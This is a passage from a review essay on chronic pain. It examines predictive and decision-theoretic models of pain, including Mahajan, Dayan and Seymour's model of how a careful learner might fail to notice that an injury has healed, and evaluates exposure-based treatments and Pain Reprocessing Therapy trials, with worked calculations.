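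The chronic observer in Eckert's model also fits some patients badly. Its belief would not change if a doctor blocked every noxious signal, yet lidocaine patches relieved pain after shingles. Its belief does not vary during the day either, whereas Apkarian's patients reported large spontaneous changes in their pain. With less extreme values in the model, signals would affect the belief again, but harmless signals could then correct it.

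### Could the theory fail?

A suitable choice of prior and precision can explain any single pain rating. If a patient feels a pain of 50 from a signal of 20, the prior might be 80 with the same precision as the signal, or 60 with three times the precision. The theory becomes testable only when researchers measure or manipulate these quantities separately and predict the rating in advance. Zamfira and colleagues list ways to do so, such as making a stimulus more or less variable. They also warn that asking patients how certain they are may not measure precision, because confidence, the conscious feeling of being sure, is not the same as precision.

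Verbal versions of the theory can also be made to fit opposite results. Zamfira and colleagues suggest that placebo relief occurs when an expectation of relief weakens prediction errors from the body, and that nocebo pain occurs when a precise expectation of harm amplifies them. But in the simple formula, amplifying the error would reduce nocebo pain. Someone who expects 70 and receives a signal of 30 has an error of −40, so giving that error more weight lowers the pain they feel. A more complicated model might resolve this, for instance by measuring the error against an expectation that the body is safe, but theorists would have to specify that model before seeing the data.

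Kang's false-shock experiments are harder for the theory to explain, because healthy volunteers rarely reported a shock when none was given, even when they had good reason to expect one. The theory can account for this if signals from the hand are very precise. But it must then also explain why signals from a healed back are so much less precise that an expectation of pain can outweigh them for years.

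### Expecting a sensation and expecting harm

Predictive theories often use the word "pain" for several different things that a brain might predict. In Eckert's model, the hidden state is both the condition of the body that causes noxious signals and the pain a person feels. But a person can predict one without the other. A marathon runner may expect a great deal of pain without believing that anything is damaged, and someone told that they have a tumour may believe they are in danger without expecting any particular sensation.

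Predictions of threat also seem easier to change than sensations. In Harvie's virtual reality experiment, learning changed fear much more than pain. Pain can also occur without distress, as in pain asymbolia, a rare condition that can follow brain damage. *Pain suffering and the self* (Gerrans, 2024) describes patients who say they feel pain, sometimes intense pain, but are not distressed and do not try to avoid it. A model with a single probability of pain cannot represent either case.

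Brain scans suggest that expectations do not all work in the same way. The neurologic pain signature is a pattern of brain activity that researchers use to detect pain from noxious stimuli. According to Atlas, cues that predict strong or weak pain can change this pattern, but placebo treatments reduce pain without affecting it. *Placebo treatment affects brain systems related to affective and cognitive processes* likewise concludes that placebos act mainly outside the processing of nociceptive signals. A placebo might therefore change what a sensation means to someone more than the sensation itself. In *Isolating Brain Mechanisms of Expectancy Effects on Pain*, Necka, Akintola and colleagues (2025) set out to compare the two kinds of expectation directly by combining pain cues with a placebo cream in the same 40 healthy volunteers.

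Active inference makes "expectation" more ambiguous because it also treats goals as expectations. A person "expects" a normal body temperature in the sense that they act to maintain it. Someone with chronic back pain expects pain in the ordinary sense but acts to avoid it. A model of such a patient therefore needs separate terms for the sensation they predict, the damage they infer and the outcome they want. Researchers could then change one at a time, for example by convincing patients that a movement is safe while warning them that it will still hurt. If the pain fell, the belief about damage would have contributed to it. The model would need another explanation for the pain if only the fear fell.

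## Why might a careful learner fail to discover that an injury has healed?

Someone with a bad back can find out whether it has healed by bending, but bending may hurt, and may do more damage if the injury is still there. Ben Seymour, a pain researcher at the University of Oxford, and colleagues have built a theory of chronic pain around this dilemma. Eckert's chronic observer learned nothing useful from any signal, whereas the learner in Seymour's theory interprets its signals correctly. But it also chooses which signals to receive, and sensible choices can leave it with too little evidence to correct a mistake.

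### Pain as a control signal

Seymour (2019), in *Pain*, argued that pain exists mainly to steer behaviour away from harm. When a child touches a hot stove, pulling the hand back limits the burn, but most of the benefit comes later, whenever the child avoids the stove. In this account, nociception detects harm, and pain is the punishment signal that the brain generates and uses to correct its values.

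A punishment signal can differ from the sensory signal. Seymour cites conditioning experiments in which a painful stimulus reliably came before food. After training, the animals stopped reacting defensively to the stimulus and prepared to eat instead. He also predicts that phasic pain, the brief pain tied to an event or movement, should be stronger when people have more to gain from learning about it. They have more to gain when they are uncertain, can do something about the pain, and will have time to use what they learn.

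A learner that learns from pain has to gather evidence about a threat while trying to avoid it. Seymour called this the information sampling dilemma, but in 2019 it was not yet central to his account of chronic pain. He listed many other possible causes, including learning too fast from pain, fear that generalises too widely, excessive dread and an unshakeable belief in injury. With so many parameters to adjust, the theory could fit almost any patient. He also accepted that many forms of chronic pain could be a normal response to extra nociceptive signals.

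### An injury that the brain has to infer

In *Post-injury pain and behaviour*, Seymour, Crook and Chen (2023) discussed tonic pain, the continuing background pain that follows an injury and often comes with tiredness, low mood and anxiety. They argued that it is useful because it keeps an injured animal resting while it heals. In laboratory rodents, painkillers restore normal behaviour after an injury, which suggests that pain causes at least some of the resting.

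Rest also keeps an animal from looking for food. One that needs a lot of energy and has no group to feed it must soon start foraging again, injured or not. People can usually rest for longer. Seymour and colleagues concluded that it is normally safer for people to assume that an injury persists than that it has healed.

The brain cannot observe an injury directly, so it has to infer one from nociceptors, touch, immune signals, the sight of blood and the person's existing beliefs. Some of the best evidence comes only from movement. A knee with a torn ligament may feel fine in an armchair but give way on the stairs. Someone who avoids the stairs because they expect pain misses the evidence that would show the knee has healed. Seymour and colleagues called this information restriction.

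They described three other ways in which the brain might miss a recovery. First, it may not fully correct for sensitised nerves and spinal circuits, which amplify incoming signals after an injury. If they double a signal from 20 to 40, but the brain assumes that they amplify signals by only a quarter, it will infer an original signal of 32. Second, nerve damage or amputation can cut off information altogether. Third, a strong belief that the injury will last can outweigh the evidence against it, as in the predictive theories.

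The proposal also gives the reward circuit a different role from the one in Apkarian's theory. Seymour and colleagues suspect that the insula, perhaps together with the anterior cingulate cortex, represents the injury, though they call this speculation. Reward circuits would then carry out some of the consequences, such as reducing interest in ordinary rewards and increasing interest in relief. If this is right, unusual accumbens activity in early back pain might occur because the brain has inferred a serious injury, and the memory of pain need not be stored in the accumbens.

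### A decision problem with a hidden state

*Homeostasis after injury* (Mahajan, Dayan and Seymour, 2026) turns part of this theory into a working model, in which injury is a partially observable Markov decision process. As in Eckert's model, the learner has to infer a hidden state from signals, but here it also chooses actions whose rewards depend on that state. The paper compares the model to a classic example in which a person faces two doors, with a tiger behind one, and can either open a door at once or accept a small penalty to listen first.

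The patient in their model is wondering whether to do something demanding, such as fetching groceries. The hidden state is either injured or healed, and the learner's belief b is the probability it gives to being injured. It has four possible actions:

| Action | Payoff if healed | Payoff if injured | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act (fetch the groceries) | +100 | −400 | Episode ends |
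| Rest | −100 | +100 | Episode ends |
| Probe (test the injured part) | 0 | −4 | New signal, new choice |
| Do nothing | −0.5 | −0.5 | New, weaker signal, new choice |

The units are arbitrary. The −400 stands for the long-term harm from further damage, and the −100 for needs that go unmet while a healthy person rests. Doing nothing differs from resting because it only postpones the decision.

### Why someone who is probably healed may still rest

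Suppose first that the learner has to choose between acting and resting straight away. It can work out the average payoff of each from its belief:

acting = 100 × (1 − b) − 400 × b = 100 − 500b

resting = −100 × (1 − b) + 100 × b = 200b − 100

Acting and resting have the same expected value when 700b = 200, so b = 2/7, or about 29 per cent. Above that, resting is better. A learner that thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of being injured expects −50 from acting and −40 from resting, so it rests, even though it believes it has probably healed.

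The threshold depends on how much worse each mistake is than the right choice. Acting while injured is 500 worse than resting, and resting while healed is 200 worse than acting. The threshold is therefore 200 / (200 + 500). For a hungry animal, the reward for resting while healed might be −400 instead of −100. The two mistakes would then be equally bad, and the animal would keep acting until it thought it was more likely injured than not.

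This is a good explanation of why careful people stay inactive for too long, but a weaker explanation of why they hurt. Mahajan and colleagues make tonic pain proportional to the learner's belief that it is injured. The learner at 30 per cent therefore has less than a third of the pain of one that is certain, although it rests just as completely. The lopsided payoffs do not directly change the learner's belief, so they can prolong pain only by leading it to choose actions that bring little evidence.

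At a belief of 2/7, both options have an average payoff of about −43. A learner that knew its true state could always choose the option with a payoff of 100. Certainty would therefore raise the average payoff by about 143, far more than a probe would reduce it.

### What a probe is worth

Each time the learner probes or does nothing, it receives a signal, a number that tends to be higher if it is injured. After a probe, the average signals for an injured and a healed body are 15 units apart, and individual signals have a standard deviation of 15. After doing nothing, the averages are only 5 units apart and the standard deviation is 30.

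If signals follow bell curves, the strength of the evidence from one step is proportional to (gap/spread)². That is (15/15)² = 1 for a probe and (5/30)² = 1/36 for doing nothing, so a probe provides 36 times as much evidence.

Evidence is easiest to add up in log odds, ln(b / (1 − b)). Once the injury has healed, the learner's log odds of injury fall on average by 0.5 with each probe and by about 0.014 with each step of doing nothing, which is half the strength of the evidence in each case. A learner that starts at 50 per cent would typically be at 38 per cent after one probe, but still at 49.7 per cent after one step of doing nothing. Reaching 1 per cent would take about 9 probes or 330 steps of doing nothing. Mahajan and colleagues' simulated episodes lasted at most 100 steps.

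Even one probe can be worthwhile. When the learner thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it is still injured, the best immediate choice is to rest, with an average payoff of 0. If it probes once before choosing, the average payoff rises to about 14, because a reassuring signal sometimes leads it to act. The probe carries a penalty of 4 if the learner is injured, so the expected penalty is 2. Doing nothing for one step would almost never change the choice, so its only value lies in the steps that follow.

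In the simulations, a learner that started out 50 per cent sure it was still injured probed several times until it was confident enough to choose. It then usually acted if it had healed and rested if it had not. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that people press a bruise or flex a sore joint, even though it hurts, for the same reason. Gate control theory cannot easily explain why someone with a painful back keeps bending it to see how it feels. That theory is the usual explanation for rubbing an injury, and it holds that touch inhibits pain signals in the spinal cord.

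Mahajan and colleagues also separately varied how much probing hurt and how much it revealed, and found that it became less attractive when it hurt more or revealed less. For example, stretching a recovering back may cause brief pins and needles but reveal a good deal about whether it has healed. If bending causes the same dull ache whether or not the back has healed, the person has little reason to put up with it.

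### When the learner stops probing

To simulate information restriction, Mahajan and colleagues gave a learner that had already healed an uncertain starting belief about its injury, halfway between the point where it would choose to act and the point where it would choose to rest. They ran 1,000 episodes with a penalty of 4 for probing while injured, and compared them with episodes in which the penalty was 16.

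When the penalty for probing was lower, the learner probed, and its belief in injury fell towards zero. The paper's text describes rest as the best final choice here, but the payoffs make activity best for a healed learner. When the penalty was higher, the learner preferred to do nothing. Its belief then changed little on average, and more episodes ended in unnecessary rest.

Probing would have carried no penalty for this learner, because its injury had healed. But the learner believed there was a 50 per cent chance that it was still injured, so a possible penalty of 16 became an expected penalty of 8. Mahajan and colleagues treat this expected penalty as the phasic pain of probing. Pain that comes from the learner's own uncertainty therefore discourages it from probing, even though it has healed.

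The general direction of this result is plausible, but the exact point at which the learner switches is harder to accept. Doing nothing for 36 steps provides as much evidence as one probe, but carries a total penalty of 18, compared with at most 16 for the probe. On this simple count, probing should still be the better way to learn. The text also describes doing nothing as free, although the listed payoffs give it a penalty of 0.5 per step. If it were free, a learner with unlimited time should never probe, even at the lower probe penalty. The switch may therefore depend on details of the simulation, such as the limit of 100 steps or the division of beliefs into increments of 1 per cent.

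### Starting from the wrong belief

The model's other cause of lasting pain is an aberrant prior, Mahajan and colleagues' term for a badly mistaken belief that the learner holds at the start of an episode. They simulated mistakes in both directions, with the penalty for probing set to 4.

An injured learner that started out nearly sure it had healed kept probing for longer, so it built up more phasic pain before it learned that it was still injured. A runner who returns to training too early might do the same. A healed learner that started out nearly sure it was injured kept that belief, and therefore its tonic pain, for longer than one with a more accurate starting belief.

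The more strongly a healed learner believes it is injured, the longer it takes to discover otherwise. By the same arithmetic as before, a learner that starts at 90 per cent needs about 14 probes to get down to 1 per cent, compared with 9 for one that starts at 50 per cent. Five extra probes delay the discovery, but they don't explain chronic pain. The problem is more serious when the initial belief is strong enough to pass the threshold for resting, because the learner then rests at once and the episode ends before it has gathered any evidence.

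In real life the same person would face the decision again the next morning, but the model covers only one episode and does not carry the belief over to the next. It therefore cannot show whether the mistake would last for months. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that faulty inference might also explain why some patients alternate between doing too much on good days and collapsing on bad ones, but did not simulate this.

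### Could the evidence stay away for years?

Information restriction might explain why a person's back hurts even when they are sitting in a chair, which avoidance alone could not. If tonic pain reflects a belief that the back is injured, that belief can also be present while they sit, and keeping still provides little evidence against it.

A learner that does nothing still gets a little evidence that it has healed. Steps in the model have no set length, but if each were a minute, the learner could discover that it had healed after 330 steps of doing nothing, or five and a half hours. For the mistake to last for years, signals at rest would have to be far less informative than they are in the simulation.

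A careful learner might fail to discover that an injury has healed if successive signals share the same error. For example, stiffness from poor sleep could make a healed back feel injured all day, so a hundred signals would provide little more information than one. The model by Mahajan and colleagues treats each signal as independent. Including shared errors would make information restriction more plausible.

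Daily life also forces people to test whether an injury has healed, since someone who avoids lifting still has to get out of bed, put on socks and sit down on the toilet. These movements should gradually correct the belief that the injury remains, unless they provide little evidence about the movement the person fears. Information restriction therefore seems most plausible for people who avoid a great deal, or who fear something they can avoid completely, such as running or heavy lifting. Many people with chronic pain keep working and looking after children, so the theory needs another explanation for them.

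The model's most awkward omission is healing. The hidden state never changes during an episode, so the learner has no reason to think that time will help, whereas real patients usually know that injuries heal. Suppose a learner is 90 per cent sure that it is injured, assumes a 5 per cent chance of healing each day, and gets no new evidence. After 30 days its belief that it is injured will have fallen to 0.9 × 0.95³⁰, or about 19 per cent. It would have passed the 2/7 threshold a week earlier and gone back to its activities without probing.

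A learner that understands healing can keep believing it is injured after it has healed only if it expects to heal very slowly or fears that everyday life keeps injuring it again. Otherwise, even if it avoided the evidence, it would eventually conclude from the passage of time that it had healed. The model's two routes, avoidance and pessimism about recovery, are therefore hard to separate.

### What the model assumes about pain

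Mahajan and colleagues say that their model assumes a link between pain and belief. The simulations can therefore show that a belief persists, but not that a person who holds it will feel pain.

Mahajan and colleagues mention an alternative in which tonic pain depends on the value of the learner's situation, meaning the total payoff it can expect from there. They would prefer this version if experiments showed that gathering information reduces tonic pain. *The control of tonic pain by active relief learning* (Seymour, Zhang, Mano and colleagues, 2018) offers some support, finding that tonic pain eased when people were uncertain about relief but could control it. This would not be expected if tonic pain reflected only a belief in injury.

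With the payoffs in the table, however, a learner that is certain it is injured rests and receives 100, and one that is certain it has healed acts and also receives 100. Value is lowest in between, when the learner doesn't know what to do. Under the alternative, where low value means more pain, a person with an obviously broken leg would hurt less than someone unsure whether their ankle is injured. The payoffs would need to change before this version could describe tonic pain.

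The model also treats phasic pain unusually. The pain of a probe depends on what the learner believes, while the evidence arrives separately as a number. The learner therefore cannot notice that a movement has stopped hurting and infer that the injury has healed, though this may be how most people find out. *Different brain systems support learning from received and avoided pain* gives the example of a patient who bends a knee some weeks after surgery, notices that it no longer hurts, and takes this as a sign that the movement is safe again.

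Mahajan and colleagues chose the payoffs by hand and call them rather arbitrary. In future work, they hope to derive them from the physical harm of injury and from what people lose by staying inactive. For now, a different but equally reasonable set of payoffs would move the 2/7 threshold and the point at which probing stops.

From the start, the learner also knows every payoff and exactly how often each signal occurs in an injured and in a healed body. The model therefore explains how a well-informed learner could fail to update a belief, but not how a person would acquire the knowledge that the calculation requires.

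### Reviewers' questions and the missing test

The journal's reviewers raised two of these issues. In Mahajan's *Response to Reviewers*, one reviewer pointed out that real activity varies in intensity. A person who trains grip strength for a living has to decide how hard to train an injured hand, because complete rest would also reduce their strength. Mahajan agreed that the model was elementary. He replied that a version in which injuries heal or get worse could include activities of different intensities and help to explain how patients pace themselves.

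The same reviewer asked which parts of the model were necessary, and whether a learner without an explicit model of injury could behave the same way. Mahajan answered that the paper described what a good solution looks like, whatever method the brain uses to reach it. He wrote that a model-free learner with a suitable memory might be able to do this, but it would need a great deal of experience, and repeatedly using a badly injured limb to get it could be fatal. He therefore thought it likely that animals are born with some knowledge of injury and refine it over time.

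No published work has yet fitted the model to patients' behaviour or brain activity. Mahajan and colleagues describe tears of the anterior cruciate ligament, which stabilises the knee, as an ideal test case. *Forward and reverse engineering the pain system* (2025), a review from the same research group, calls information restriction a hypothesis and describes its clinical uses as prospects. The review also explains how the group tested a different model, of how fear affects learning to avoid harm. They simulated learners, derived a prediction about when fear should influence choices, and then checked it in a behavioural experiment, whereas the injury model has so far only been simulated.

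Mahajan and colleagues point to one clinical observation that their model might explain. Among people with sciatica, pain that runs down the leg from an irritated nerve, those who also had muscle weakness at the start tended to recover better. Weakness is a worse symptom, but the return of strength is easy to notice and hard to misread, so it could give patients clear evidence of healing. But these patients may instead recover better because their kind of nerve compression tends to heal well, or because they get more treatment.

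In 2023, Seymour and colleagues further predicted that false visual and movement feedback in virtual reality could create an illusion of injury and cause pain without nociceptive input. Volunteers in the false-shock experiments by Kang and colleagues rarely reported pain without a shock, which suggests that such illusions will be hard to produce. Seymour and colleagues also predicted that people who become more sensitive to punishment after an injury will be more likely to develop chronic pain. The 2025 review cites research that found greater sensitivity to punishment, but in people who already had chronic pain.

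A direct test of information restriction would have to separate the evidence people receive from the exercise they get. Researchers could ask patients recovering from a knee injury to make the same movements every day, and give only half of them clear and accurate feedback about the knee's strength and stability. If the theory is right, the patients with better feedback should stop believing sooner that the knee is injured, and their pain at rest should fall as that belief fades.

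A quicker test could use healthy volunteers. Büchel proposed in *The role of expectations, control and reward in the development of pain* that researchers expose volunteers to controlled pain every day for several weeks. They could secretly stop the painful stimulus partway through and vary the penalty for checking whether it is still there. The model predicts that volunteers who face a higher penalty will check less and believe for longer that the stimulus is present. The simulations had to assume that this belief would also keep the pain going.

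## Can persistent pain be unlearned?

In several treatments for chronic pain, patients make the movements they have been avoiding to find out whether they are safe. Patients who complete these treatments should have less pain if learning maintains the pain itself. If learning maintains only fear and disability, they should become more active but have about as much pain as before.

### Testing a feared movement

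In graded exposure, patients gradually return to the movements they fear. Before each one, they say specifically what they expect to happen, for example that lifting a crate will leave them unable to get up the next day. They then lift the crate and compare the result with their prediction, to change their belief that the movement will cause harm. As with extinction in animals, the new learning does not erase the old fear, according to Schemer, Glogan and colleagues (2026) in *Exposure-based Interventions for Chronic Pain and Bodily Symptoms*. Therapists therefore vary the movements and the setting, because a patient who has lifted crates only in the clinic may be frightened again at home.

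The first clinical test involved four people with chronic back pain who were very afraid of movement. Each received exposure and graded activity, which increases activity by fixed quotas. Over 63 daily ratings, fear and catastrophizing improved only during exposure, whichever treatment came first, so increasing activity alone was not enough to reduce these patients' fear.

Schemer and colleagues also describe a larger trial that compared exposure to feared movements with cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) focused on coping with pain. Exposure improved patients' functioning more, and five sessions worked about as well as ten. Pain intensity did not differ between the treatments, though both may have reduced it by the same amount. These results are more consistent with the claim that learning maintains disability than with the claim that it maintains pain.

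In Cognitive Functional Therapy, physiotherapists combine exposure with other help. Patients first work out an explanation of their pain that includes their thoughts, emotions and habits as well as their back. They then practise painful or avoided movements in a more relaxed way, to learn that they can control the pain. They also work on sleep, exercise and stress.

The largest test is the RESTORE trial by Kent and colleagues, which *Multidisciplinary expert consensus on clinical diagnosis and therapies for low back pain* summarises. The trial compared the therapy with usual care in 492 people with disabling chronic back pain. After 13 weeks, patients who received the therapy scored 4.6 points better on a 24-point disability questionnaire, and the benefit lasted at least a year. According to Schemer and colleagues, after three years, disability and pain were still better than with usual care.

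Some patients in RESTORE also wore sensors that gave them feedback on how they moved, but this brought no additional benefit. The feedback did not include information about whether their backs had healed, so the result may not contradict Seymour's theory, even though the theory might seem to predict that better information would help.

RESTORE is good evidence that the therapy works, but weaker evidence about why. Patients in the therapy groups spent hours with an attentive physiotherapist that the usual-care group did not, and this attention could explain some of the benefit. Better sleep or more exercise could also reduce pain without any unlearning. In a separate observational study, patients who came to bend forward faster also had less pain and disability, but people naturally bend faster when their backs hurt less.

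### Reinterpreting the pain

Pain Reprocessing Therapy is more ambitious, because it aims to get rid of the pain. It tries to change the belief that pain means damage. A doctor first goes through the evidence that the patient's brain is producing a false alarm. In eight further sessions over four weeks, the patient pays attention to the pain, first while sitting still and later while making feared movements, and practises seeing it as unpleasant but safe. The therapist also helps with difficult emotions that might make the pain worse.

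Ashar, Gordon and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Pain Reprocessing Therapy vs Placebo and Usual Care*, tested the therapy in 151 people from the area around Boulder, Colorado, whose back pain had lasted ten years on average. They randomly assigned 50 to the therapy, 50 to continue their usual care, and 51 to receive an injection of salt water in the back. The patients who got the injection knew that it contained no drug, but had watched two videos about how placebos can relieve pain even when people know they are getting one.

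The five-year figures come from Awesome Capital's *Brain Retraining Yields Lasting Relief of Chronic Back Pain* (2025), a repost of a Medscape report. Pain scores are out of 10, and "recovered" means a score of 0 or 1.

| | Therapy | Placebo | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pain before treatment | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| After treatment | 1.2 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| One year later | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
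| Five years later (adjusted) | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Recovered after treatment | 66% | 20% | 10% |
| Recovered at five years | 55% | 26% | 36% |

These are remarkable results for a month of talking and moving, especially in people who had been in pain for a decade. But the five-year percentages make all three groups look better than they should, because they include only the 113 of 151 patients who took part in that follow-up. They correspond to 21 of 38, 10 of 39 and 13 of 36 people. In the original analysis, Ashar and colleagues counted anyone with missing data as not recovered. Applying the same rule at five years would give 42, 20 and 26 per cent.

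The gap between the therapy and usual care also shrank, from about 2 points after treatment to 0.7 at five years. Some people in the usual-care group may have recovered on their own. Others may have treated themselves, because after the first month the researchers gave this group a chronic pain workbook and access to a website called Unlearn Your Pain. The gap between the therapy and placebo shrank less, from 1.7 points to 1.3.

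The people who delivered the therapy had helped to develop it. Howard Schubiner carried out the medical assessments, and Alan Gordon was one of the two therapists. Scimex's *Pain reprocessing therapy could help those with mild chronic back pain* lists their interests: Schubiner co-owns a company that sells his books on mind-body conditions, and Gordon founded a pain psychology centre. Their enthusiasm and skill may have contributed to the results, so other therapists might get smaller effects.

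### Did the belief change first?

The therapy is meant to ease pain by getting patients to stop believing that pain means damage. Ashar and colleagues measured this belief with a questionnaire that also covers fear of movement. Scores fell much further with the therapy than with placebo or usual care. Among patients who received the therapy, those whose scores fell more tended to get more pain relief, but the correlation was 0.44, so the change in scores accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in relief.

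The researchers then used mediation analysis, which tests whether a treatment could affect one outcome by changing another. The change in belief during treatment helped to explain the effect on pain at most follow-ups, and the change in pain during treatment helped to explain the later effect on belief. Both changes happened in the same month, so neither analysis can show which came first. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance.

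Ashar and others looked for further evidence in how patients described the causes of their pain, in their own words (*Reattribution to Mind-Brain Processes and Recovery From Chronic Back Pain*, 2023). Schemer and colleagues report that a shift from physical explanations to ones involving the mind or brain also mediated the relief. This supports the intended mechanism, but the therapist had spent a month teaching patients that explanation, and patients whose pain had just eased had good reason to accept it.

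Catastrophizing did not mediate the relief, and the therapy had no clear effect on it at five years, but Cognitive Functional Therapy reduced it considerably. The fear-avoidance model puts catastrophizing at the start of the cycle, which is hard to reconcile with patients recovering without much change in it. Perhaps the narrower belief that pain means damage is what matters.

Researchers could establish whether beliefs or pain change first by asking patients about both every day during treatment. If changes in belief drive the relief, a drop in fear one day should predict less pain the next more strongly than a drop in pain predicts less fear.

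### What the brain scans showed

Ashar and colleagues scanned patients before and after treatment while a device pushed their backs outwards by one of four amounts. Allowing for differences at the start, patients rated the pressure 13 points less painful on a 100-point scale after the therapy than after placebo, and 20 points less painful than after usual care. This supports the claim that beliefs can amplify pain from a physical stimulus, but the ratings came from patients who knew which treatment they had received.

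The brain results are less convincing. The researchers identified 16 regions whose activity rose with back pain, then tested whether the therapy reduced that activity. It did so in part of the cingulate cortex and a region at the front of the prefrontal cortex compared with placebo, and in the left insula compared with usual care. With 16 regions and two control groups, the researchers made 32 comparisons. Three passed their significance threshold, but one or two would be expected to pass even if the therapy had no effect on the brain.

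Ashar and colleagues also looked for an effect of treatment in the nucleus accumbens but reported none, and they did not test its connectivity with the medial prefrontal cortex. The trial therefore provides little evidence about Apkarian's circuit. When patients rated their ongoing pain after treatment, the front of the prefrontal cortex and the insula were more strongly connected than before with the part of the cortex that handles touch. The researchers suggested that patients were paying more attention to signals from the body, but acknowledged that others had linked stronger connectivity in this part of the cortex to more pain.

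In a later analysis of the trial, *Auditory Hyperresponsivity in Chronic Back Pain*, Panzel and colleagues (2026) compared how 142 of the patients and 51 pain-free people responded to sound. According to HealthDay's *Auditory Hyperresponsivity Via Neural Pathways Seen in Chronic Back Pain* (2026), the patients found harsh sounds about one standard deviation more unpleasant than the pain-free people did, a larger difference than for pressure. After treatment, patients who had received the therapy found the quieter sounds less unpleasant than those who had received placebo did.

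Unlike a learned link between bending and pain, a general tendency of the brain to amplify unpleasant sensations would explain why someone dislikes a noise. The therapy may partly reduce this tendency, which people might have before they ever hurt their backs.

### Other patients, other kinds of pain

About nine in ten of the Boulder patients were white, all had at least some college education, and most had mild or moderate pain. In Behounek (2026), *Pain Reprocessing Therapy Reduces Chronic Back Pain for Years, Study Finds*, Ashar said that the sample was too uniform and that the control group could be improved. A second trial was meant to address both problems but was still unpublished in March 2026. Pilot studies in migraine and fibromyalgia have found that patients accept the therapy, but such studies are not designed to show whether it works.

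Researchers have tested Cognitive Functional Therapy more widely. In a *Book of Posters*, De Lira, Meziat-Filho and colleagues describe a trial comparing the therapy with a sham procedure in 152 patients in Brazil's public health service. The sham controls for attention better than usual care does, but the therapists still know which treatment they are giving.

Exposure has been less effective when the pain has a known physical cause. In people with painful nerve damage from diabetes, an eight-week programme improved activity and disability only slightly, and the improvements were not statistically significant. This fits the idea that exposure works by removing mistaken fears, since some of these patients' precautions do protect their feet. But many participants dropped out, so the weak result may reflect problems with the programme more than the type of pain.

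### Does relief show that the pain was learned?

Successful retraining shows that learning can reduce pain, but not that learning caused it. People who move next to a railway line often wake whenever a train passes, but after some weeks they learn to sleep through the night, even though the trains are still running. A patient might similarly learn to feel less pain from a disc that is still damaged.

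Public accounts often assume that the brain activity that changed with treatment had been causing the pain. NIH's *Retraining the brain to treat chronic pain* (2021), for example, took the trial to suggest that people can learn to reduce the brain activity that causes some chronic pain. The trial showed that pain fell and some brain responses changed, but not that those responses had caused the pain.

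The choice of patients makes the inference even harder. Ashar and colleagues looked for people with no clear bodily cause of pain and excluded those whose legs hurt more than their backs, which can be a sign of nerve compression. Twenty patients in the therapy group already had spinal scans, all showing at least one abnormality. Schubiner judged that none of these abnormalities was causing the pain. He may well have been right, because they are common in people without pain, but nobody tested his judgement by numbing the nerves concerned. The trial's success cannot prove that the pain came from the brain, because the researchers assumed this when they chose the patients.

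Recovery after therapy is stronger evidence that a patient's pain was learned if people with a bodily source of pain rarely recover after the same therapy. Suppose a doctor thinks there is an even chance that a patient's pain is learned. If 70 per cent of people with learned pain recover after the therapy and nobody else does, a patient who recovers must have had learned pain. If 35 per cent of people with a bodily source also recover, the chance that the patient's pain was learned rises only to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.35), or 67 per cent. Researchers could measure the actual recovery rate for pain with a bodily source by giving the therapy to people whose source is known, such as patients waiting for a hip replacement.

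Expectation alone can relieve back pain. *Impact of contextual factors on patient outcomes* reviews a 2019 trial in which 63 people knowingly took placebo pills. Their pain fell by an average of 0.62 points, while that of 59 people who didn't take the pills rose by 0.11. Trials of talking therapies can't hide from patients which treatment they are getting. In the Boulder trial, some patients spent nine hours with experts who told them their pain could disappear, others had a single injection they knew was inert, and all of them then rated their own pain.

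Defenders of the therapy can reasonably point to the size of its effect. After Ashar and colleagues adjusted for initial pain, its advantage over a real placebo was 1.8 points, more than twice the advantage of the placebo pills over no pills. Time with a therapist doesn't usually produce that much relief either. VA San Francisco's *Landmark clinical trial found that an interdisciplinary VA Whole Health Team approach* (2026) reports a trial of 764 patients in which CBT was not significantly better than usual care at reducing how much pain interfered with their lives. But those patients were quite different from the ones in Boulder, and CBT is usually meant to help people cope with pain rather than end it.

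The relief also lasted for years, which counts in the therapy's favour because a placebo effect might be expected to fade. Placebo relief can continue after the placebo stops, though. *Brain and psychological determinants of placebo pill response in chronic pain patients* found that people who responded to dummy pills had about 20 per cent less back pain, and that this relief continued during breaks from the pills. Those breaks were much shorter than the therapy's five-year follow-up.

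A more fundamental reply is that expectation is part of the predictive explanation, not a rival to it. In predictive theories, a false expectation of danger sustains the pain, so changing that expectation should relieve it. That is fair, but it means these trials can't decide between the theories, because changing expectations also reduces pain that nobody thinks is learned, such as pain from a hot plate.

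A more specific test would use a drug that strengthens extinction, or levodopa if it changed how patients learn. The main candidate for strengthening extinction is D-cycloserine, an antibiotic that also acts on a receptor involved in memory. If patients hurt because they have failed to extinguish a memory of pain, the drug should make exposure work better and do little on its own. *A randomized pharmacological fMRI trial investigating d-cycloserine and brain plasticity mechanisms* (Thomaidou, Blythe and colleagues, 2022) studied the drug's role in learned pain responses.

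D-cycloserine's record in psychiatry is not encouraging. *Treatment expectancy and credibility as predictors of concentrated exposure treatment outcomes* describes a trial in obsessive-compulsive disorder, where exposure is a standard treatment. Patients did equally well with either of two doses of the drug or a placebo. If D-cycloserine also failed in chronic back pain, it might be because the drug does not strengthen extinction enough, so the failure would be weak evidence about whether the pain was learned.

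### Recovery as a jump between two states

*Landau model to illustrate the process of learning and unlearning* (Valenzuela, 2023) describes unlearning as a sudden change, whereas most of the models so far describe it as a gradual correction. The mathematics comes from physics, where Lev Landau used it to describe transitions such as iron becoming magnetic.

In her model, φ stands for how a person perceives a symptom. It is negative if the symptom seems threatening, positive if it seems safe, and zero if it seems neutral. The person tends to settle at the low points of a curve, as a ball settles in a valley. Writing E for what experts have told the person and H for their history with the symptom, the curve is

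F = −Eφ + (a/2)φ² + (H/3)φ³ + (b/4)φ⁴

E is positive for reassuring information and negative for alarming information, while a positive H stands for an alarming history. The number a falls when people take in less from their surroundings, and b is a positive constant. At the bottom of a valley the curve is level, which gives

E = aφ + Hφ² + bφ³

Suppose a is −1, and H and b are both 1. With no expert information, there is a threatening valley at −1.62 and a safe one at 0.62, and the threatening one is deeper. A patient in the threatening valley who receives reassurance of 0.5 moves only to −1.45. Once reassurance passes 1, that valley disappears and the patient jumps to about +1. If the reassurance then stops, they stay on the safe side, at 0.62, but an alarming message of only about −0.19 will send them back.

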